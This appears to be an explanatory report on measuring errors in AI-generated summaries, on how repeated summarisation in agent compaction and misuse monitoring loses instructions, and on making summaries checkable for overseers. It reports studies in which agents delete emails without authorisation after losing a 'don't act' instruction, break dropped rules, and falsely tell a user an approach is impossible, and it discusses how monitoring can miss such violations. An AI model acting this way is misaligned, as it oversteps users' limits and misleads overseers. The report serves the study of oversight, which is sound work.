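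The checker flags 3.385% of the summaries, nearly seven times the true rate of inversions. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening. For a flagged rate *p*, it is

estimated rate = (*p* + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For this collection, that gives (0.03385 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is correct.

The estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the agency's test had put specificity at 96.5% instead of 97%, the formula would give an impossible rate of −0.15%, because a checker with that specificity should flag 3.5% of a collection with no errors, which is more than it actually flagged. Overstating specificity is harder to notice. If specificity is really 96.5% but the agency enters 97%, the checker will flag 3.88% of the summaries and the estimate will be 1.15%, more than twice the true rate.

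Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a very large test. With 200 faithful summaries, the uncertainty in specificity alone gives the 0.5% estimate a 95% margin of error of ±3.1 percentage points. With 7,500, the margin is ±0.5 points, so the agency still couldn't rule out a rate near zero. A margin of ±0.1 points would take about 190,000 faithful summaries, nearly twice as many as the agency has.

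*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) ran into this limit when it used the formula to correct GPT-5.4's counts of similar pairs in reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 had classified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs correctly, a specificity of 96.8%, so the study set the estimate to zero whenever GPT-5.4 labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. The 95% Wilson interval for the true specificity is 91% to 99%. That may be good enough when similar pairs are common, but not when errors affect only one summary in 200.

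The correction also assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same. Godbole and Jia tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of texts by six language models. They measured the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck's error rates on one model's texts, then used them to correct its estimates for the other five. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true error rate on average, in percentage points.

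| Texts | No correction | Rogan–Gladen | Threshold matched to the error rate | Threshold for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts written from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction made the estimate worse in three of the four cases. It worsened it most when the checker's error rates were measured on texts from the model with the fewest errors, because those texts had too few unsupported claims for the measurement. In that case, the average distance for CNN and Daily Mail summaries rose from 4.5 points to 65.6.

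Setting the threshold so that the share of texts flagged in the labelled sample equals the share that people found faulty worked best, because false alarms and misses then cancel out. For the agency, this threshold would flag about 500 summaries. It would be good for estimating the error rate but poor for finding inversions, since many of the 500 would be false alarms and the same number of inversions would go unflagged.

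Comparing two summarisers is riskier still if the agency measures the checker's error rates on only one of them. In one test in Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. When the same error rates were used for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, and the whole 95% interval had Gemma behind. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 on Gemma's answers, barely above the 1.00 of random guessing, and to 1.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting this sum, minus one, for each model before trusting any corrected comparison. The agency's checker would do well on this measure, with a sum of 1.77, so a good score does not protect against the problem with rare errors.

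### Combining human labels with automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects the flagged rate with a random sample that people have labelled, and doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose people read 3,000 random summaries and find 15 inversions (0.5%), while the checker flags 102 of the same summaries (3.4%), overstating the rate by 2.9 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 3.385% it flagged in the whole collection gives an estimated inversion rate of 0.485%.

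A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and uses the checker only for a small adjustment:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the collection − flagged rate in the sample)

The best weight λ depends on how well the flags predict the human labels, and for this collection it is about 0.11. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 leaves out the checker's flags.

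Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the uncertainty of each method. With 3,000 random human labels, the 95% margins for the agency's collection would be:

| Method | Margin around 0.5% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.25 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.82 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.63 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.24 points |

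For an error this rare, two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than using the human labels alone. PPI++ gives a slightly more precise estimate, an improvement equivalent to adding about 290 human labels. The checker helps so little because people will find only about 15 inversions in the sample, while the checker raises about 90 false alarms, and the random variation in those false alarms outweighs the information about inversions.

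Corrections are more useful when errors are common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimate has its greatest advantage over human labels when the true rate is near 50%. Even then, the judge must be accurate enough for the estimate to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

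*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Eight models judged each other's answers to exam questions, making 56 pairings. The judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of these pairings, and in none in a second test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% overall accuracy, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking random answers by hand. The paper's formula gives a factor of ten for the agency's collection.

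Choi and colleagues also calculated how expensive a human label must be before a judge saves money, using the API prices of 10 October 2026. The break-even cost ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 per label for the six useful pairings. In the other 50, the judge wouldn't save money however expensive the labels were. Cheaper models won't change this, because measuring the judge's error rates takes the same number of human labels even if the judge is free.

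Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen formula stays correct when faulty texts are more common in the labelled set than in the collection, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. An agency can therefore use error rates from a planted-error test, in which half the summaries may be faulty. Prediction-powered inference does not stay correct when the proportions differ, so it requires a random sample of the agency's own collection.

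*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the correction reliable when human labels are scarce. It uses the labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the failure rate and the error rates within those ranges that together best fit all the data. This method never gives a negative rate. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping the texts by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%.

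### Auditing what nobody flagged

About 100 inversions remain among the 96,615 unflagged summaries, roughly one in 970. A person who reads a random sample of 3,000 should find about three. That is a lot of work for three errors, but it is the only direct way to learn what the checker misses in real use.

If the audit finds exactly three inversions, the best estimate is 97 among all the unflagged summaries. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 33 to 284. If people have also read the flagged summaries and confirmed 400 inversions, the total is between 433 and 684, or 0.43% to 0.68% of the collection. Reading the same number of summaries, 6,385, chosen at random from the whole collection would give a wider interval, about 0.36% to 0.71%, and would find about 32 inversions instead of 403.

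The audit also estimates sensitivity on real errors, which a planted-error test can't do. Here the estimate is 400 out of 497, or 80%, with a range of 58% to 92%.

The audit has about a 4% chance of finding nothing. The rule of three is a quick way to interpret such a result. If *n* random cases contain no errors, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 3,000 summaries, the limit is 0.1%, so up to about 97 inversions could remain. If the audit found none in 100 summaries, nearly 2,900 could remain.

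Human mistakes also matter at such low rates. A reader who wrongly labels one faithful summary in 1,000 as inverted will add three false cases to the three real ones and double the estimate. A second person can catch these mistakes by rechecking only the few summaries that the first reader marked. Inversions that the first reader missed are harder to deal with, but planting a few errors in the audit would show how often that happens.

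The case for auditing is strongest when a checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With no flags, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is.

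In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, yet the gate passed all 220. The gate never used the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. Testing the judge alone with planted errors would not have revealed this fault, so an agency should test and audit the whole system, including the step that turns scores into flags.

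### Sampling by risk

Auditors will find more inversions if they concentrate on sources where inversions are likely. Sources with many negations, hedges or quotations give a summariser more chances to make mistakes, and simple word lists can identify many of these sources. Sources whose conclusions a model would probably reject also need closer checking, because models are more likely to reverse those conclusions without flagging the change.

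If a fifth of the unflagged summaries (19,323) come from high-risk sources and contain 80 of the 100 missed inversions, the best way to estimate the total number missed is to read 1,500 of the high-risk summaries and 1,500 of the others. This should find six or seven inversions, compared with three in a random sample of 3,000, and the estimate should be as precise as one from about 4,700 summaries read at random.

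The auditor must weight each group by its size. If the high-risk sample contains six inversions and the other sample none, the estimate is 19,323 × 6/1,500 + 77,292 × 0/1,500, or about 77 inversions. Pooling the samples would give 6 in 3,000, or 193 inversions among the 96,615 summaries.

The gain depends on how well the auditor judged the risk. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that focusing labels on cases where a model seems uncertain works well if its uncertainty matches its real errors, but can produce very noisy estimates if it doesn't. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same problem when scores were confident on cases where human labels varied.

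As a simpler starting point, they recommend sorting the texts into groups by the checker's score, sampling each group in proportion to its size, and averaging the human labels. When the texts were sorted into ten groups, a further correction based on the scores reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Taking equal samples from every group can be wasteful if most texts are in one or two groups. Choi and colleagues found that, with 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 points for equal samples and 2.5 for proportional ones.

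Proportional sampling is safe but finds few rare errors, so an agency that looks mainly for inversions has reason to sample more from the high-risk group. If it took all 3,000 readings from that group, it could expect to find about 12 inversions, but it would know nothing about the other 77,292 summaries. A new type of source or an update to the summariser could raise the error rate there without anyone noticing.

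## What is lost when AI agents' records are summarised repeatedly

The checks described so far compare a summary with the record it summarises. AI agents can produce more text than a person, or even a model, can take in at once, so some systems summarise the summaries. A checker that compares each new summary only with the summaries it was made from may miss errors that those summaries already contained.

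### Trees and chains

Monitoring is one use of repeated summarisation. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the method Anthropic used to spot abuse of the feature. A model first reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The second step is needed because some harm is visible only across many interactions. For example, a request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

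The other setting is compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When an agent's working history nears that limit, the software that runs the agent prompts the model for a summary and replaces the earlier history with it, and the agent continues from there. The next time the window fills, the model summarises a history that begins with its own previous summary.

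Monitoring builds a tree of summaries that needs few layers. If each report covers 200 texts from the layer below, a report in the second layer covers 200 interactions, one in the third covers 40,000 and one in the fourth covers 8 million. Compaction builds a chain of summaries that grows for as long as the agent works. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran coding and research agents on tasks lasting hours. At the lowest limit they set, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its history an average of about 28 times per run.

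### How errors add up

If each of *n* steps has an independent chance *p* of reversing a claim, the chance of at least one reversal is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of four summarising steps independently has a 1% chance of reversing a claim's meaning, the chance of at least one reversal is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. A second reversal could restore the original meaning, but at these rates that almost never happens.

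The formula treats every claim and every step alike, so it can overestimate or underestimate the share of claims reversed. It overestimates when the same claims are at risk at every step. Suppose 2% of claims conflict with what the model learned in training and each has a 50% chance of reversal at every step, while the rest are never reversed. The first step reverses 1% of all claims, but four steps reverse only 1.9%, because fewer vulnerable claims remain after each step.

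The formula gives too low a figure if damage at one step makes the next error more likely. The audit-log report could go wrong like this:

1. "The reviewers found no evidence that the agent had altered the log, but two of nine sessions are missing."
2. "The reviewers found no evidence that the agent had altered the log."
3. "The agent did not alter the log."

The second version is true but leaves out the reason for caution, and a model that sees only that version has less to stop it from writing the third. (Certainty also grew over repeated paraphrases of X-ray reports in Belem and colleagues' tests.)

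The rate of loss varies between rounds of summarising. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project rules in a simulated conversation, such as a ban on using the popular Redis software for caching, and had a model summarise it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the rules survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. A steady 9% loss per round would have left 75% after three. The second and third rounds each lost more rules than the first, even though they only roughly halved the text and the first cut it to a ninth of its length. This is probably because the first round could remove padding, while the later ones had to remove content.

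### Why a check against the previous summary misses earlier errors

If the first summary of a record changes "no evidence" to "evidence" and the second summary repeats the error, an entailment check between the two will correctly pass, because the first entails the second. Later checks between successive summaries won't catch the error either, because they don't use the original record.

Checking each summary against the text it summarises can work in principle. If the record entails the first summary and the first summary entails the second, then the record entails the second. But this method is reliable only if no check makes a mistake. If one check misses an error, later summaries are checked against text that contains it.

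The table shows what happens over four steps, each with a 1% chance of reversal, if a checker catches 80% of the reversals it could detect and somebody corrects them.

| What the checker compares | Reversals left in the final summary |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9% |
| The last summary with the one before it | 3.2% |
| Every summary with the one before it | 0.8% |
| The last summary with the original | 0.8% |
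| Every summary with the original | 0.25% |

A single check against the original does as well as four checks between neighbouring layers. The last row is a best case because it assumes that a checker that misses an error still has an 80% chance of catching it the next time.

An agent's summaries can be checked against the original record only if that record was kept, and it may be too long to check in full. In one set-up, Salle and colleagues saved the full history to disk before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve task scores, but it would give a checker or an investigator something to compare the summaries with.

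### Which instructions agents lose

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. One model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and a judge model decided whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries lost 19% of the constraints, or 24.5% according to a second judge model.

| Kind of constraint | Share lost |
|---|---|
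| Feature requirements: what to build | 6.2% |
| Process instructions: how to work | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusions: what not to do or change | 36.8% |

An explicit reminder is not enough to prevent such losses. In the team's experiments, the summarising prompt asked for constraints "that should persist", but the summaries still dropped them. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition, even if incorrectly. An agent can also recover many feature requirements from the files it has written, but those files seldom record what the user ruled out.

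Their second test tracked three rules through long programming tasks in which agents had to recreate existing software. The rules barred agents from copying the original program, using the internet or building on the original's code. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Once a summary omitted a rule, nothing in the agent's context restated it.

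Those averages combine very different models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never dropped all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Claude also compacted much less often, so the figures for late compactions probably come mostly from models that drop more rules. That would make the decline look steeper than it is for any one model. The constant-rate formula is wrong here too, but this time it predicts too much loss. If each compaction removed the same share of the surviving rules as the first did, 2.9 of the three would be missing by the tenth.

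The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw began before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not cause it. An agent already breaking a rule may also be less likely to write it down, which would explain why the rule went missing. The losses did not show in task scores. The two models with the largest context windows scored about the same however often they compacted, so an overseer can't assume from a good result that the agent still had its instructions.

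### Deleted emails

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent does after such a loss. A user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any session. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

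Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Of the 75 sessions without it, 28 had deletions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). The difference is large, although the sessions are not fully independent because they came from 20 random starts with five continuation messages each.

Repeating the instruction after compaction still left 13 sessions with deletions, down from 30. One possible reason is that a summary can change the task as well as omit the instruction. In one session shown in the paper, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that then reads "don't act until I tell you to", followed by "continue", could take "continue" as permission to delete.

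Across a wider set of tests, the summarisers retained only 17% of such constraints on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 81% in Salle and colleagues' sessions, because the two studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues studied side constraints, which limit how an agent does a task without being part of its goal, so they excluded most feature requirements, which survive best. They also inserted most of the constraints into very long histories, some joined together from over 100 separate chats, and mainly used smaller open models to summarise them. Even the best summariser kept only 28.6% of the 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues. On one set of histories, retention rose to about 90% when the history was a tenth as long.

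Their remedy keeps constraints on a separate list. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint onto the list, which the software attaches to every new summary. The summariser never rewrites the list, so its items don't face a new risk at each compaction. The list retained over 90% of constraints in all three test scenarios, and models then complied 93% to 96% of the time in multiple-choice tests. The method covers only what users write, so it would miss a rule that the agent read in a policy document.

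### When losing a prohibition amounts to reversing it

A summary reverses the instruction "Do not delete any emails" if it tells the agent to delete them, and omits it if it doesn't mention deleting emails. In Salle and colleagues' sessions, the judge found that summaries contradicted only three of the 269 constraints (1.1%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 3.2%). The other losses, about one constraint in six, were omissions.

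The effect of omitting an instruction depends on what the agent would do without it. Losing a prohibition on deletion changes nothing if the agent would ask before deleting anyway, but if the task leads naturally to deletion, the agent acts as though the user had allowed it. In the inbox test, the agent did this in roughly three of every eight sessions that lost the instruction.

People also tend to forbid what they think an agent might otherwise do. The rules in Zahn and Chana's test deliberately differed from common defaults. A model that has lost the rule against Redis, a caching program, may well choose Redis because it is popular. A lost prohibition is therefore more likely to matter than a lost sentence picked at random. Losing a permission is usually safer, since the agent may ask again.

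Lost facts are easier to notice than lost rules. When Zahn and Chana had a model compress 2,000 facts about drugs and then asked it about individual facts, it answered 40% correctly, said it lacked the information for the other 60%, and invented no answers. But an agent about to break a forgotten rule has no reason to check whether the rule existed. In their other test, the model carried on with full confidence.

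A summary can reverse the meaning of a record by leaving out a withdrawal. If a manager approves a change and later withdraws the approval, a summary that reports only the approval implies that the agent may still proceed. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested small open models on office tasks with a ledger of what each agent was allowed to do. Of 42 summaries that stated a permission the ledger did not support, 18 followed an approval that somebody had withdrawn. Another 21 followed a remark by a person with no authority to approve anything, which is closer to an attribution shift.

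False permissions appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. These are minimum rates, because the language models checking for them saw only summaries that a simpler program had flagged. To measure the effect of false permissions, Chu restarted agents from the point where their history was summarised. The agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summary, in seven when neutral filler replaced the false permission, and in none with the full history. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Chu pooled these runs after seeing the results and the whole reduction came from one model.

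An agent may stop obeying a prohibition even if the prohibition survives compaction. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that a rule requiring something, such as a certain format, is reinforced each time the model follows it, because the result stays in the conversation. Obeying a prohibition leaves no such trace, and the original rule competes with a growing amount of later text. Finding the prohibition in the summary therefore does not show a checker that the agent will obey it.

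### Summaries that reopen settled questions

Compaction can also change how cautious an agent is. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding session in which a user wanted to copy text from a terminal without stray spaces and line breaks. In its reasoning, the agent worked out that an add-on could intercept the copying function, and decided to build one. Its history was compacted before it wrote any of the code. It then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

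Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly restarted the session from just before that point. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 with the software's ordinary summaries. The summariser had no access to the agent's reasoning, which contained the decision, and 26 of the 35 summaries inverted the meaning of the agent's conclusion by stating flatly that the copying could not be intercepted.

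Some agents then treated the false verdict as their own finding. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that no suitable interface existed. In 12 of the 35 runs, the agent doubted a claim in its summary and checked it, but the claim was nearly always a minor one about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle.

However, the false verdict may not have caused most of the failures. There was no clear link between having the verdict in the summary and keeping the plan, and several agents overturned the verdict. Another compaction method, which shortens the history by fixed rules and writes no verdict, did no better (12 of 35). Losing the reasons for the decision may have been enough to cause the failures. Six of the 15 agents whose history was not compacted raised the same doubts about the plan, but all six resolved them in the plan's favour.

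A third method, designed by Woolford, kept the agent's visible messages word for word and let the agent search the full history. It preserved the plan in 24 of 35 runs. On a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, a version of this method that could not search the reasoning preserved the plan in 14 of 20 runs, while ordinary summaries preserved it in none. All these runs replay one session, which the researchers chose because compaction had derailed it. They show how such a reversal can happen, but the 26 in 35 is not an estimate of how often it does.

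### What this implies for monitoring

The published accuracy figures for monitoring summaries cover only the first layer, which is summaries of single interactions. Anthropic staff compared such summaries with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries with minor faults. At that rate, a report based on 200 summaries would include about eight that are not accurate enough.

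Errors in a few summaries may hardly matter when the evidence is a broad pattern. A report that a user is running a click farm will still be right if eight of 200 summaries are wrong. An error matters much more when the evidence is in one interaction, such as a single attempt to buy ingredients for explosives, because no other summary can make up for it.

Sumers and colleagues give no such figure for the second layer, which they describe as harder to measure. They report that the combined summaries were "highly reliable indicators" of usage patterns. Reviewers reached this view by reading a report and, if it suggested a violation, opening the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Checking the original interactions can catch an error from either layer, but reviewers would not check them if a report wrongly suggested there was no violation.

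The compaction studies measured what agents' own summaries lose and, in some cases, what the agents did next. Applying their results to monitoring is an inference, but it has some basis, because in both tasks a model must decide what to leave out before anyone knows which details will matter. Monitoring may do better because it has fewer layers of summary, the originals remain available, and the prompt focuses on harm, whereas an agent's summary mainly serves to get the work finished.

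The inference is most worrying for prohibitions. Whether deleting ten emails was a routine clean-up or a breach depends on an instruction that may appear only once, long before the deletion. If monitoring summaries drop that instruction as often as agents' summaries do, the resulting reports will describe violations as ordinary work, even though every statement in them is true. To measure this, a monitoring team could select interactions in which an agent broke a user's instruction, run them through both layers, and count how often the final report still mentions the instruction. The count should include reports that raise no concern, because nobody would otherwise open them.

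## Writing summaries that overseers can check

Some faulty summaries will get past every automatic check, and then only the reader can catch them. In experiments, readers often miss their errors. A wrong summary can even change what people remember of an event they watched themselves.

### Memory after a wrong summary

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied how often AI summaries of a video go wrong and how wrong summaries affect people who have seen it. They first asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of two nearly identical animated clips. In each clip, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. A checker that tests only the claims a summary makes would miss the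 omission.

In the second part, participants watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read an AI-generated summary that was either accurate or misleading. In a recognition test on the video, 84% answered correctly after an accurate summary and 45% after a misleading one, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Khusainov's Russian account, *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), adds that the effect persisted whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written the text. A "written by AI" label would therefore probably not protect readers from this effect.

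The experiment tested misleading statements, so it doesn't show how leaving the collision out of a summary affects people's memory. It also tested memory alone, whereas an official can usually go back to the record. But many summaries are written so that people don't have to. An official who read a long file last month and refreshes their memory from a summary before deciding is in much the same position as the participants.

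### Reviewing an agent's work

People who review an AI agent's work often can't check its summary from memory, because they were doing something else while the agent worked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such reviews, each with 12 people. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

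In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, participant and agent together got 16 of 31 wrong: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve price comparisons. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had never scrolled to the relevant part of the page, an omission that can go unnoticed even when the log accurately describes every step the agent took.

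In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. They found the most errors with a "specification" summary, fewer with a summary that had citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably, and displays of the overall process encouraged this reasoning.

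The third study tested a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. Participants found errors faster than with the old interface (−0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only 12 participants, these estimates are very uncertain. Still, an agency that judged a new format by its staff's speed and confidence could easily adopt one that let just as many errors through.

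Experienced people also take shortcuts when overseeing AI. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents at work, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. An overseer could easily treat a pass from an automatic checker the same way.

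### Asylum interviews at the British Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses AI summaries when it decides asylum claims. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, into short documents for caseworkers. All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the tool suspended, identifies the underlying model as GPT-4o in its October 2026 report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

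The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot. Caseworkers with the AI tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Assessors sampled decisions from both groups and found similar quality.

The result on quality is weaker than it looks because technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. The pilot therefore measured the quality of decisions made without those summaries, and the 23-minute figure does not include the specialists' time. Even after this screening, 23% of users were not fully confident in the remaining summaries, although that is only about six of the 26 survey respondents.

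In live use, specialists have checked about 0.3% of the summaries, according to Open Rights Group. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, gives the results from the Home Office's replies to freedom of information requests. Of 203 summaries checked, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Illingworth does not account for the other 19.

A summary failed if the specialists judged it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scored it 2 or below for factual consistency. The 45 failures may therefore include summaries that were accurate but unhelpful. They may also exclude some with serious omissions, because the marking form counts missing key facts under a separate relevance score, and a low relevance score alone doesn't fail a summary.

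Open Rights Group's conclusion that the error rate is higher in live use than in the pilot may be true, but the two rates measure different things, since the pilot's 9% explicitly included missing information. The published figures also don't show how many of the 45 reversed something the claimant said, dropped a hedge or confused two speakers.

If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be between 17% and 28%. Illingworth estimates that the Home Office handled roughly 70,000 cases in those four months. If each case had one summary, between 12,000 and 20,000 would have failed the same check.

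The Home Office responds that people make the decisions. A spokesperson told WIRED that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The minister Alex Norris wrote in an April 2026 parliamentary answer that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (*Asylum*, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

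Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were time spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This goes slightly too far, because caseworkers described the summary as a refresher, which may have replaced a second reading or helped them find their way through the first. But the evaluation doesn't show which, and Sim and colleagues' memory experiment applies most directly to summaries used as refreshers.

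Errors in these summaries are also unlikely to be discovered. An inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months. Claimants know the facts best, so they would be the most likely to notice a missing one. They can correct the record of the interview, but they never see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them that it has used AI. Showing them the summary would add another check.

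### Quoting the decisive sentences

A summariser can't drop the "no" from a sentence if it quotes the sentence exactly. The safest way to quote is for the model to choose sentence numbers and for an ordinary program to copy those sentences from the record. If the model types the quotation itself, it may get the words wrong, as AI assistants did in the EBU's tests of news answers. A program can at least catch such errors by searching the record for the exact words.

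Some indirect evidence suggests that copying helps. Woolford and Suzuki's agent kept to its plan more often when the software preserved its messages word for word, although the agent could then also search its full history.

A model that copies sentences can still choose the wrong ones. The systems in Sim and colleagues' study left out the only important event in a short clip, and they could have left it out of a list of quotations just as easily. It should help to start with the question the overseer has to answer, such as "Did the agent alter the audit log?", and require a quotation that bears on each possible answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results give this some support, since people found the most errors with the specification summary.

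### Linking claims to passages

A link to the source lets the reader check a claim without searching the whole record. In the Home Office's pilot, the designers left out references to the transcript for technical simplicity, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. Only 42% of the users surveyed felt the summary gave them the right amount of information.

But readers have to open the links, and many won't. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary of search results were less likely to click the links below it. Citations also came only second in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison. So it is better to print the source sentence beside the claim and link to the surrounding text.

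In October 2026, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, applied linking to the records of software agents. Their method works in three steps:

1. A program divides the agent's history into pieces of evidence, and keeps the original words and location of each.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviours, each with a demand, an action and a response, and arranges these by task.
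3. A language model reads the result and lists the decisions that the user should verify, with the evidence for each.

No language model takes part in the first two steps, so the evidence reaches the third step in its original words, which isn't possible with a summary of summaries.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. In one example, the agent's clean-up would have deleted data that the user wanted to keep. The monitoring models received only the part of each session before the objection. Averaged over eight models, the score for identifying the decision (out of 1) rose from 0.42 with the plain history to 0.47 with the organised evidence. One of the two scores for locating the evidence rose from 0.51 to 0.56. These gains are modest, and an overseer who looked only at the decisions the monitor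 listed would still miss many that mattered.

Another part of the benchmark shows why the evidence should cover what the agent did as well as whether its work passed the tests. The team made 500 changes to software behaviour, each of which left all the existing tests passing. For example, a program that had counted only exact matches now also accepted answers with a similar meaning. A developer who relied only on the tests would accept all of these changes. On most measures, the organised evidence helped models find them. However, these experiments measured AI monitors, and people may gain more or less from the same evidence.

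### Labelled fields for certainty and speaker

A summary can mark doubt in the sentence itself or in a separate field. In August 2026, Kwon tested which survives better when a model compresses the text again. The experiment used 60 claims, each written in two forms. For the contractor's allegation, the two forms would look roughly like this:

- Bracketed remark: "The gaps were deliberate (one contractor, unverified)."
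- Labelled fields: "CLAIM: the gaps were deliberate. SOURCE: one contractor. CERTAINTY: unverified."

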